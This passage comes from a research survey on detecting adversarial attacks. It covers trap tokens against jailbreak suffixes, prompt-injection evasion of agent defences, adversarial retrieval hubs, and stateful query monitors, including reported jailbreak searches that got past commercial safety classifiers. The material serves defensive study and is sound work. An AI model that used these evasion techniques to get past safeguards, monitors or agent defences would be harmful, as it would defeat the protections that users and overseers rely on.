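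In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later searched for triggers that the detector responds to much as it does to ordinary text. The table gives their results on film reviews for BERT and two older kinds of network.

| Classifier | Ordinary triggers caught | New triggers caught | False positive rate with new triggers | Classifier's accuracy under new triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
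| Convolutional network | 99.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Recurrent network | 100% | 36.1% | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 49.8% | 30.5% | 15.5% |

On the convolutional network, the detector flagged attacked reviews less often than ordinary ones, yet the classifier got almost every attacked review wrong. The attacks evaded the detector less completely on the other two models, but a detector that flags 20% to 30% of ordinary reviews would be of little use.

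### Trap tokens and decoys in chat models

In recent work on chat models, "honeypot" often means a decoy reply. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) answers suspected attacks with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that an automated search stops too early. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) offers bait over several conversation turns to get the user to reveal what they want. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to deceive attackers. None of these decoys depends on a planted signature in the attacker's prompt.

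The method Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Snare* is closer to the original idea. They choose 100 "trap tokens" that rarely occur in ordinary text and fine-tune a chat model so that an attacker's search favours suffixes containing them. The training also keeps harmful replies to such suffixes unlikely. The search should then either stall or produce a suffix containing trap tokens, which the defender can find by simple matching.

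The tests of Snare covered three models and five suffix attacks, with 100 harmful requests for each pairing of model and attack. Among these attacks, Probe is a faster form of GCG, Transfer is designed to produce suffixes that work on several models, and JSAA makes small random changes to a suffix.

| Attack | Successful jailbreaks | Traced |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 4 | 3 |
| Probe | 5 | 1 |
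| Transfer | 91 | 91 |
| JSAA | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 124 | 109 |

The overall tracing rate of 88% comes mostly from one attack, Transfer. Without it, Snare traced 18 of 33 successful jailbreaks, or 55%. The other 15 succeeded without leaving this trace, even though the attackers made no effort to avoid it. False alarms were rare on Qwen and Llama, at 0.23% of ordinary texts, but reached 4.95% on Vicuna, where the matching is less exact.

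Snare's main benefit is that most attacks fail. The average success rate was 53% without a defence and 8.3% with Snare, before any tracing. The traps themselves probably don't explain this drop. On Qwen, only 20% of the prompts that GCG produced contained a trap token. When the attacker knew all the trap tokens and avoided them, the share fell to 1%, but the attack still never succeeded, even with eight times the usual number of search steps. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to attack whether or not the search entered a trap.

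No attack succeeded in the adaptive test, so it can't show whether a successful attack would have to contain trap tokens. The test also covered only GCG on Qwen, whereas all five untraced GCG jailbreaks in the main experiment were on Vicuna.

Unlike the image trapdoors, which have a signature for each class, Snare uses the same trap tokens for every harmful request. Finding one of these tokens in a prompt suggests that someone optimised a suffix against a protected model, but doesn't show which reply they wanted. Du and colleagues limit tracing to suffix attacks, since handwritten jailbreaks and prompts rewritten by another model don't reliably pick up the tokens.

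## What hiding a trace costs the attacker

An attacker who knows about a trapdoor, or any other detector, needs an input that both succeeds against the model and evades the detector. Such inputs are only part of the set A of successful attacks, so the attacker may have to accept a lower success rate, a less useful result, a more visible change or a longer search. If these drawbacks are large enough, a trace may be useful to a defender even when attackers can remove it.

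### Attack strength and detectability

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured what an attacker gives up by hiding data poisoning, which means adding false examples to a model's training data. They used simple linear models trained with LASSO, a method that keeps only the most useful features. An existing attack chose each false example to raise the model's error as much as possible. That objective didn't require the example to stay close to the real data, so the search pushed it to the edge of the allowed region.

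The researchers mixed two of these false examples with 40 real ones from each of three datasets (spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress). Three of the four outlier detectors ranked the false examples as the most unusual in every dataset. When the researchers required each false example to stay within a set distance of a real one, most of the detectors no longer ranked the false examples as the most unusual.

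In one experiment on an artificial dataset of 50 points, a single false example lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when there was no detector. With a detector that rejected distant points, an attacker who knew the cut-off could lower accuracy only to about 94%. Having to pass the detector therefore reduced the damage by about three quarters.

Frederickson and colleagues suggest that how much harm an attacker must give up to hide a trace depends on how robust the model is. Doing much harm to a robust model takes extreme inputs, which are easy to notice, whereas tiny changes are enough to fool most deep networks. This is a conjecture, because Frederickson and colleagues tested only LASSO, but it fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that even the largest changes they needed on CIFAR-10 were imperceptible.

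### When the two aims conflict

An attacker usually combines fooling the classifier and passing the detector in a single objective, with a weight on the second aim. Bryniarski and colleagues explain why this can work badly. The gradients for the two aims often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that helps fool the classifier makes the image easier to detect, and the next step undoes the first. The search may also keep making the image look more ordinary long after it would pass the detector, while the classifier still labels it correctly. They call this "perturbation waste" because the attacker has used up the allowed change on an aim already achieved.

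Neither problem makes the aims incompatible, because an image has thousands of pixels and a change that helps with one aim need not harm the other. Bryniarski and colleagues designed a search that avoids most of the conflict and tested it on four published detectors. In the table, an attack succeeds if the image receives the wrong label the attacker chose and passes a detector set to a 5% false positive rate. The last two columns differ in how much the attacker could change each pixel.

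| Detector | What it examines | Success originally reported | Success, limit of 2.6/255 | Success, limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | Similarity to a planted signature | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations | 13% at most | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | 9% at most | 93% | 100% |
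| Steganalysis | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

With the tighter limit, Dense Layer Analysis still stopped 17% of the attacks. With the looser one, which is common in this field, evading the detectors did not lower the attacks' success rate. Even at a false positive rate of 50%, which no service could tolerate, between 62% and 98% of the attacks succeeded under that limit. The attacks also needed little computing time, a few minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. The steganalysis result is slightly weaker evidence than the others because the researchers attacked their own simplified reimplementation of the detector.

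*TriScore* (2026) shows how much the measured cost can depend on the weight. TriScore is a detector for images unlike those a network was trained on. The table gives the share of attacked images that the network misclassified and the detector missed.

| Importance of passing the detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 33% | 16% |
| Best setting for the attacker | 96% | 97% | 87% | 99% |
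| Highest setting tested | 24% | 15% | 20% | 22% |

At the highest setting, the attack did worse on three of the four networks than one that ignored the detector. A researcher who tried only that setting would have concluded that the detector was hard to evade.

The attacker's true loss in success rate from hiding a trace is s − s′, where s is the highest rate any attack could achieve without a detector and s′ is the highest any attack could achieve while also passing the detector. Any experiment measures only what one particular search achieved, which may be well below s′. If the attack without a detector is already close to s, the experiment can overstate the loss but can hardly understate it.

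An attacker can sometimes hide a trace without weakening the attack. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a detector that measures how far an image's activations lie from those of ordinary images. The detector flagged every attacked image when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker took it into account. The second attack still succeeded just as often, with no larger changes to the images.

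*SpaNN* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns placed on part of an image. As the researchers put more weight on evading their detector, the patches lost their effect on the model faster than the detector lost its ability to find them. A patch has to dominate the network's response from a small area, which may leave less room for concealment than changes spread over a whole image. But as with MTK, the detector's designers ran the adaptive test themselves.

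### Harmless wording and weaker instructions

Hiding a trace might weaken an attack more in text, because the text still has to convey the attacker's instruction to the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used an automatic rewriter to make prompt injections look harmless to a detector. With only the detector's outputs to work from, the rewriter raised the share of injections that the detector missed to nearly 100%. But the rewriting also softened the instructions, so the target model was less likely to follow them.

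The loss of effectiveness mattered least for injections that had worked well before rewriting. Emoji-substitution injections had always succeeded before rewriting, and they produced the largest share of the detector's confident misses. The kinds that had originally worked no more than 23% of the time produced none. These figures come from only 13 injections of each kind, but they suggest that a strong attack can become less effective when concealed and still succeed.

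In other tests, too, how much attackers lost by hiding a trace depended on the task. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that attacks succeeded only slightly less often when they had to avoid improbable wording, which agrees with the results for fluent suffixes. MTK's designers found a larger loss, since the attack setting that most often evaded MTK drew a harmful answer only 21% of the time. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker can fool probes for harmfulness while a jailbreak still works, but that concealment made a model less accurate at writing database queries.

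### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of language-model defences. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of these had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but most of the group's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

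Only six of the twelve defences are detectors. The others add protective instructions to the prompt or train the model to resist attacks, so breaking them reveals little about traces. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON check how a model behaves when it reads the suspect text.

The main tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads messages and files that may contain injections. One language model repeatedly proposed new injections, and another judged how close each came to working. This search made up to 800 attempts per task. The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of attempts covers only the tasks on which the search succeeded.

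| Detector | Success of a standard injection | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard hindered the attacker most. It cut the attacker's success rate by 29 percentage points and more than tripled the median number of attempts to 46, which is still very few for an automated search. It also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed for its users. A version with fewer false alarms would presumably stop fewer attacks. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the standard injection.

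Many of the successful injections read like routine workplace instructions. A filter that rejected them would also reject real instructions of the same kind, so Nasr and colleagues expect that catching them would considerably raise the false positive rate.

Data Sentinel looks for an effect trace. It prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of an injection. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case while making the target model perform a task the user hadn't requested. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without the defence.

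MELON relies on a trace that seems closer to the attacker's goal. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text. Yet on Llama 3.3, 76% of the attacks succeeded when the search had no information about MELON, and 95% succeeded when it had full information. An injection often makes the agent repeat the harmful action in the second run, but it doesn't have to, because the attacker needs that action only in the real run.

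The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to write injections for $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans because many people tried each combination but the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

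### A trace that follows from the goal

AI agents can now design the search methods used in these attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), two independent runs produced very different optimisers that both beat 33 earlier methods. A detector fitted to the traces of one optimiser may therefore soon be out of date. A trace that follows from the attacker's goal should stay useful for longer, because it would appear whichever search method the attacker used.

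The clearest example comes from retrieval systems, which store an embedding for each item in a collection. For each query, the system returns the items whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Some items happen to be close to many queries, and researchers call them hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* that an attacker can turn almost any image or sound clip into a hub by altering it slightly. An advertisement altered this way could appear in response to thousands of unrelated searches.

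To match many queries at once, an item has to lie near their centre. Scale all embeddings to length 1, and let q_1, …, q_n be the queries and h the attacker's item. The average similarity between h and the queries is

(1/n) Σ (h · q_i) = h · c, where c = (1/n) Σ q_i.

The vector c is the average of the queries. However the attacker finds h, its average similarity to the queries can be high only if h points in roughly the same direction as c, and this average can never exceed the length of c. In one test with image captions as queries, that maximum was 0.454 and the attacker's images reached 0.392. The average similarity between a caption and the image it described was 0.311, so a typical caption was closer to the attacker's image than to the right one.

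A defender can measure the result by running many sample queries and counting how often each item comes first. The test had 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, so an image came first for five captions on average. The strongest natural hub came first for 102 captions, and the adversarial hub for 21,136.

This count is almost the same quantity as the attacker's objective. To keep it within the natural range, the attacker would have to limit the hub to first place for at most 102 captions, or 0.4% of them, compared with about 85% without that limit. Hiding the change to the picture weakens the attack much less. Halving the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the hub's share of first places from 85% to 63%, but the hub is just as obvious at 63% to a defender who counts first places.

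Weaker attacks produce a weaker signal. In one test with image queries, the adversarial hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. But it was in the top ten results for 91% of the queries, so counting top-ten appearances might have exposed it more clearly.

Defences against natural hubs already use this kind of count. Querybank normalisation compares each item with a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that match too many of them. It reduced the adversarial hub's share of first places from 85.1% to 0%, although the hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of queries. The bank has to resemble real user queries, and the system must update its calculations whenever someone adds an item. With a version that needs less computation, the hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

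*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scans a collection for hubs. It counts how often each item appears among the first 20 results and compares the count with the median. In two collections of about 5,000 images with ten planted hubs each, the ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs, and the 20 most suspicious included all ten.

The tool also measures how widely an item's matches are spread over different topics. If p_j is the share of its matches that come from topic j, and there are m topics, the spread is

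−Σ p_j log p_j / log m.

Spread ranges from 0, for an item that matches a single topic, to 1, for an item that matches all topics equally. With ten topics, an item that divides its matches equally between two has a spread of log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30. Hubs designed to match every query had a spread of 0.92.

### Hubs aimed at one topic

An attacker who wants to reach only people searching for financial advice, for example, doesn't need to match every query. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for single topics in two ways. For some, they used all captions containing a chosen word. For others, they sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by the similarity of their embeddings and targeted one group. The table shows how often these hubs ranked first.

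| Hub's target | Target queries | Other queries | Target queries, with normalisation | Other queries, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 28.6% | 0.2% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| One group of similar captions | 100% | 8.6% | 95.3% | 0.1% |

Normalisation had stopped the universal hub from ever ranking first, but it hardly affected these topic-specific hubs on their target queries. A typical query bank contains few queries on any one topic, so a hub that matches only those doesn't stand out.

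The overall count was also much smaller. Without normalisation, the word hubs came first for about 0.2% of unrelated captions, or around 50, fewer than the strongest natural hub's 102. The group hubs came first for 8.6%, or roughly 2,100, so a simple count could still reveal them. Normalisation removed most of these unrelated matches and left the attack on the target topic almost intact.

Habler and colleagues found that a defender can recover the signal by counting within each topic. They placed ten single-topic hubs in a collection with 15 harmless items that matched queries on many topics. The single-topic hubs had a spread of only 0.06. When the tool scanned all queries together, the harmless items took all ten places on the review list, so it found none of the attacker's hubs. When it scanned only queries on the target topic, it found all ten hubs.

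The overall scan still ranked the attacker's hubs as more suspicious than nearly everything else in the collection, with an AUROC of 0.995, but the list was too short to include them. Scanning by topic avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. Reviewing ten items for each of 100 topics could mean checking up to 1,000 items in a collection of 5,000. The defender must also divide the queries into topics that roughly match the attacker's choice.

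A hub found in this way carries a target trace, because the topic in which its count is unusually high is probably the one the attacker chose. The trace doesn't show that anyone acted maliciously, since a harmless item can also match many queries. The trace also shrinks as the attacker's goal narrows. If the attacker wants an item to rank first for just one query, that ranking is no sign of an attack, because most useful documents rank first for some query.

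An attacker could also try to cover many topics with many narrow items. Habler and colleagues did not test that strategy, but they did vary the share of adversarial items in five collections. The count separated hubs from ordinary items perfectly when hubs made up no more than 2% of a collection. At 30%, the average AUROC fell to 0.82 because so many hubs had changed what was normal for the collection. Habler and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade hub detection to future work, as do Zhang and colleagues, so it is unknown how much reach an attacker could keep while staying below a defender's threshold.

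## Traces outside the single input: queries, batches and agent behaviour

A hub stands out only when a defender sees how many queries lead to it. The search for an adversarial example can also leave evidence outside the example. An attacker who can't see inside a model has to learn about it from its answers, which usually takes thousands of similar queries. The service that answered them has a record of the search, even though the finished input may look ordinary.

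### Why a search repeats itself

NES and similar attacks estimate gradients from a model's answers. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can measure how the loss L changes in a random direction u by comparing two nearby images:

slope along u ≈ (L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) / 2σ, for some small number σ.

If the two losses are 2.31 and 2.29 and σ is 0.01, the slope is about 1. The slope in one direction gives little information about an image with thousands of pixel values, so the attacker combines many estimates at every step. Thirty steps with 50 directions each, at two queries per direction, would take 3,000 queries, nearly all of them close copies of the same picture. If the service returns only a label, the search takes longer.

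*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting this repetition with a "stateful" detector, which keeps a record of earlier queries. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike, even after a small rotation or change in brightness. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account and the detector clears its record. The threshold would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them in random order.

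Two standard attacks always succeeded against this defence, as long as the attacker kept opening new accounts. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary attack, which starts with a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm, so it can raise at most one per 51 queries, and both attacks set off alarms at almost exactly that rate.

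Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised their queries. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms, roughly a third of the maximum, in about 13,400 queries. The attacker would still need nearly 100 accounts to produce one adversarial image, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are expensive.

### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their system, Blacklight, therefore keeps one record for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users. To compare images quickly, it stores a short fingerprint of each one:

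1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It cuts the rounded values into overlapping stretches, usually of 20 values each. It converts each stretch into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
3. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint, and flags a new image that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier image.

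A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 stretches. Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of them, or 0.7%, so close copies have nearly identical fingerprints. The hash also includes a secret random number, which prevents attackers from computing the fingerprints.

The table compares the two systems on CIFAR-10. ECO is a search that doesn't estimate gradients, and HopSkipJump is a faster relative of the Boundary attack. The last two columns show how often attackers succeeded if they continued after being detected.

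| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Success, Chen and colleagues | Success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The older detector flags so few queries because it clears its history after each alarm. Blacklight detected every attack in tests on four datasets, usually within seven queries, although the Boundary attack took 19 to 48. Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1%.

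Li and colleagues call similarity between queries a "fundamental invariant" of these attacks. They argue that the attacker has to send at least two similar images, because the final image must lie within a small distance of the original. That would make the trace necessary, but the argument assumes that the attacker sends the original, or something close to it, as well as the final image. Two images can also be close together without sharing half of their fingerprints. In a simulation of an ideal attacker who needed only about three queries, Blacklight detected 81% of PGD attacks.

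Later adaptive attacks were much more damaging. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues. Standard attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against the strongest defence, but the best adaptive attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four. Stateful defences are generally vulnerable because every rejection gives the attacker some information about which queries the defence treats as similar.

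A defender could use a broader definition of similarity, but this would also flag more ordinary users who happen to send similar pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off and derives upper bounds on the detection rate.

### Searches against deployed chat models

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported a search of this kind in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They attacked the separate classifiers that safeguard commercial chat models by blocking dangerous questions about biology. The attacker sees only whether the classifier blocks each query. The search produces text that helps harmful questions get past the classifier, including questions that were not used in the search.

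| Classifier | Queries | Cost | Average score before the attack | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 0% | 25.5% |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 0% | 75.6% |

The score measured how many required technical details the model's answers contained. The researchers used a handwritten jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals, so the search only had to defeat the classifiers.

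Davies and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to stop by judging one interaction at a time, but that the search draws many flags. By comparison, 660,000 ordinary queries would produce about 330 flags at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++.

An attacker who learns only whether each query is blocked would find it hard to keep the flag rate that low. A yes-or-no answer carries up to 1 bit of information when both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.006 bits on average when one of them occurs 0.05% of the time. Keeping flags at the ordinary rate would therefore probably take many times more queries.

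The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have ended the search early, unless the attacker had spread it over many accounts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter write-up of the work, recommends monitoring for patterns across many interactions and says that both companies have developed measures against the attack.

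The finished text may also be more unusual than the classifiers' failure suggests. An example the researchers published from a simpler test is a jumble of unrelated words and code fragments, which a perplexity filter might well flag.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups requests with similar embeddings. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

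The main tests used hacking tasks that an attacker had split into innocent-looking parts, not searches by an optimiser. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55% of the attacks. Six testers also spent two months trying to defeat the monitor by hand. The monitor caught some of their ordinary jailbreaks as well, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts.

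Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested their own version of this monitor against automated searches. The monitor lowered the success rate of the institute's attack from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. Success here means only that a harmful request passed the defence, because the researchers did not examine any replies. The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each query separately.

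### Testing a batch of inputs

Statistical tests can reveal a difference in a group of inputs that is too small to see in any one of them. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared batches of suspicious inputs with training data using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = max over f of [ (1/n) Σ f(x_i) − (1/m) Σ f(y_j) ].

Here the x_i are the n suspicious inputs, the y_j are m ordinary ones, and f is any function from a chosen family. The test finds the function whose average differs most between the two batches. It then repeats the calculation on batches drawn at random from the available data, to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

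In experiments on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data, the test detected batches of 10 to 100 adversarial inputs, and 50 were often enough. It can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial.

Grosse et al. argue that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. Even if this is true, the difference could be too small to detect in practice, as it was when Carlini and Wagner applied Grosse et al.'s test to CIFAR-10. Grosse et al. acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks can defeat their approach, though these attacks need more computation.

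A simple example shows how the size of a batch matters. Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and attacks raise the average score by 0.2. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so the shift becomes easier to see as the batch grows. For a test that flags 5% of ordinary batches and 90% of attack batches, the defender needs

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.2)² ≈ 214.2, or 215 inputs.

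The top 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 10% lies more than 1.282 above it.

| Inputs in the batch | Attack batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 25 | 26% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 215 | 90% |
| 400 | 99% |

One false alarm in every 20 batches would be too many for most services. Lowering the rate to one in 1,000 would take 478 inputs instead of 215, a modest increase for a 50-fold reduction in false alarms.

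Attacks mixed with ordinary traffic are much harder to find. If 10% of the inputs in a batch are attacks, the average shifts by 0.02, and the defender needs about 21,400 inputs to detect the shift. If 1% are attacks, the defender needs more than 2 million. The defender therefore has to group suspicious inputs first, for instance by account, and an attacker can make that harder by using many accounts.

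The calculation also assumes that the scores are independent, but one user's inputs usually resemble each other. For example, a hospital that uploads only X-rays will differ from the average user even though it isn't attacking the model.

### An injected goal in an agent's actions

An attack on an AI agent can leave a trace in what the agent does afterwards. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some invoices, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, its log will show normal steps, then the invoice with the instruction, then an action unrelated to the summary.

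Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small neural network to find this pattern. For each step, the network takes as input the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it used, the result, and information about whether the action involves someone outside the user's known contacts. It classifies whether the agent followed an injection, and labels each step as harmless, the point where the injection entered, part of the hijacking, or an injection that the agent resisted.

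The data consist of 12,536 logs with 71,024 labelled steps. No task template appears in both the training and the test data.

| Measure on the test logs | DriftNet |
|---|---|
| F1 for detecting hijacked agents | 0.983 |
| Attacked logs in which it found the exact entry point | 98.7% |
| Resisted injections wrongly flagged as hijackings | 0 of 218 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking logs wrongly flagged | 2.9% |

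The network also found 93.2% of the cases in which the agent did some normal work before obeying the injection, compared with 17.1% for a simpler detector based on surface features.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on real agents. The logs are synthetic and come from a single generator, and a pattern in the users' identities lets a simple lookup table classify 86% of the logs correctly. The injections also appear to be ordinary generated text that nobody optimised against a model or a detector, so the results can't show that an optimised injection would leave the same trace.

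There is still some reason to expect an agent's behaviour to leave a trace of the attack's objective. If the attacker wants the agent to send files to an outside address, the agent has to send them however the injection is worded, and that action reveals the attacker's goal. It does not show whether anyone used an optimiser.

A detector might not always recognise the action as hostile. For example, an attacker who wants the agent to recommend a particular supplier only needs to change its answer to a normal request slightly. The evidence may also be spread over several logs, as in the split hacking tasks that Brown and colleagues studied. A detector that reads completed logs can help repair the damage but can't prevent it.

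### Searches that leave no queries

A query record is useful only if the attacker searches by querying the defender's service. In a transfer attack, or after a search on an exact copy of the model, the service receives only the finished input. Chen and colleagues state that their detector can't catch such attacks. Every new user's history begins with a single query, so a detector has to let a one-query history pass unless the query itself is suspicious. An attacker with a good enough copy therefore doesn't have to leave a trace in the query history.

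Attacks prepared on a similar model instead of the target are less reliable. In a test by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, images prepared on one network made a second network give a wrong label 59.1% of the time, but the attacker's chosen label only 18.8% of the time. Training the second network on adversarial examples from several other models lowered these rates to 16.4% and 1.0%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest combining this training with query monitoring, so that attackers face an obstacle whether they query the target or prepare images on another model.

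Copying a model can require many similar queries, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* mentions stateful defences against this too. These defences don't help with open-weight models, because an attacker can download the model and run GCG on it without sending queries to anyone else.

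## What can be proved about undetectable attacks

If an attacker searches on a private copy of a model, the defender can examine only the finished input. Experiments on such inputs test one detector at a time, whereas a proof can cover every possible detector, or at least every detector that runs fast enough. But each proof depends on assumptions about where the attacker's inputs come from and what the defender can compute.

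### A limit for attacks chosen from ordinary inputs

Consider an attacker who doesn't alter anything. They draw ordinary inputs at random, try each one on a copy of the model, and keep one that achieves their goal. Let p be the fraction of ordinary inputs that achieve the goal by chance, and let a be the detector's false positive rate. Then

TPR = P(flagged and successful) / p ≤ a / p.

The inequality holds because the flagged inputs that succeed are a subset of all flagged inputs, which make up a fraction a of the total. Suppose there are 100,000 ordinary inputs, p is 0.1 and a is 0.01. Then 10,000 inputs succeed and the detector flags 1,000. Even if every flagged input is a successful one, the detector catches only 10% of the successful inputs.

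| Share of ordinary inputs that succeed (p) | Average draws per success | Highest possible TPR, FPR of 1% | Highest possible TPR, FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | no limit | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | no limit | no limit |

When p is 0.001 and a is 0.01, a/p is 10. A true positive rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is empty.

A similar limit applies to an attacker who draws N ordinary inputs and keeps the one that scores best on some objective. The detector can flag the chosen input only if it would flag at least one of the N, which happens with probability at most N × a, where a is its false positive rate. With ten draws and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 10% of these attacks.

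Both limits hold for every detector that examines only the chosen input, even if it has unlimited computing power, access to the model's activations and an exact description of how the attacker chose the input. They don't apply to detectors that also examine query records, which would include the rejected draws if the attacker had tested them on the defender's service.

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, applies the same inequality to "quantilizers", AI agents that choose at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of always taking the best one. If an agent chooses from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of choosing at random from all the options, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. The selection bound applies the inequality to the chance of being flagged instead of the expected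 harm.

### What counts as ordinary

The bound holds only if the attacker draws from the same population the defender used to measure the false positive rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs, and an attacker would accept any of them. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 20% of the photographs this attacker picks. But picking from ordinary photographs doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular picture of a dog to be labelled "cat".

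A plainly harmful request breaks the assumption. Very few users ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, so a filter that detects the subject can flag nearly all such requests and hardly any others. More generally, if no input is more than M times as common among attacks as among ordinary inputs, the true positive rate is at most M × a. Selecting from ordinary inputs gives M = 1/p. For a request that ordinary users almost never send, M could be in the millions, and the bound then places no useful limit on detection. The same is true of GCG's gibberish suffixes.

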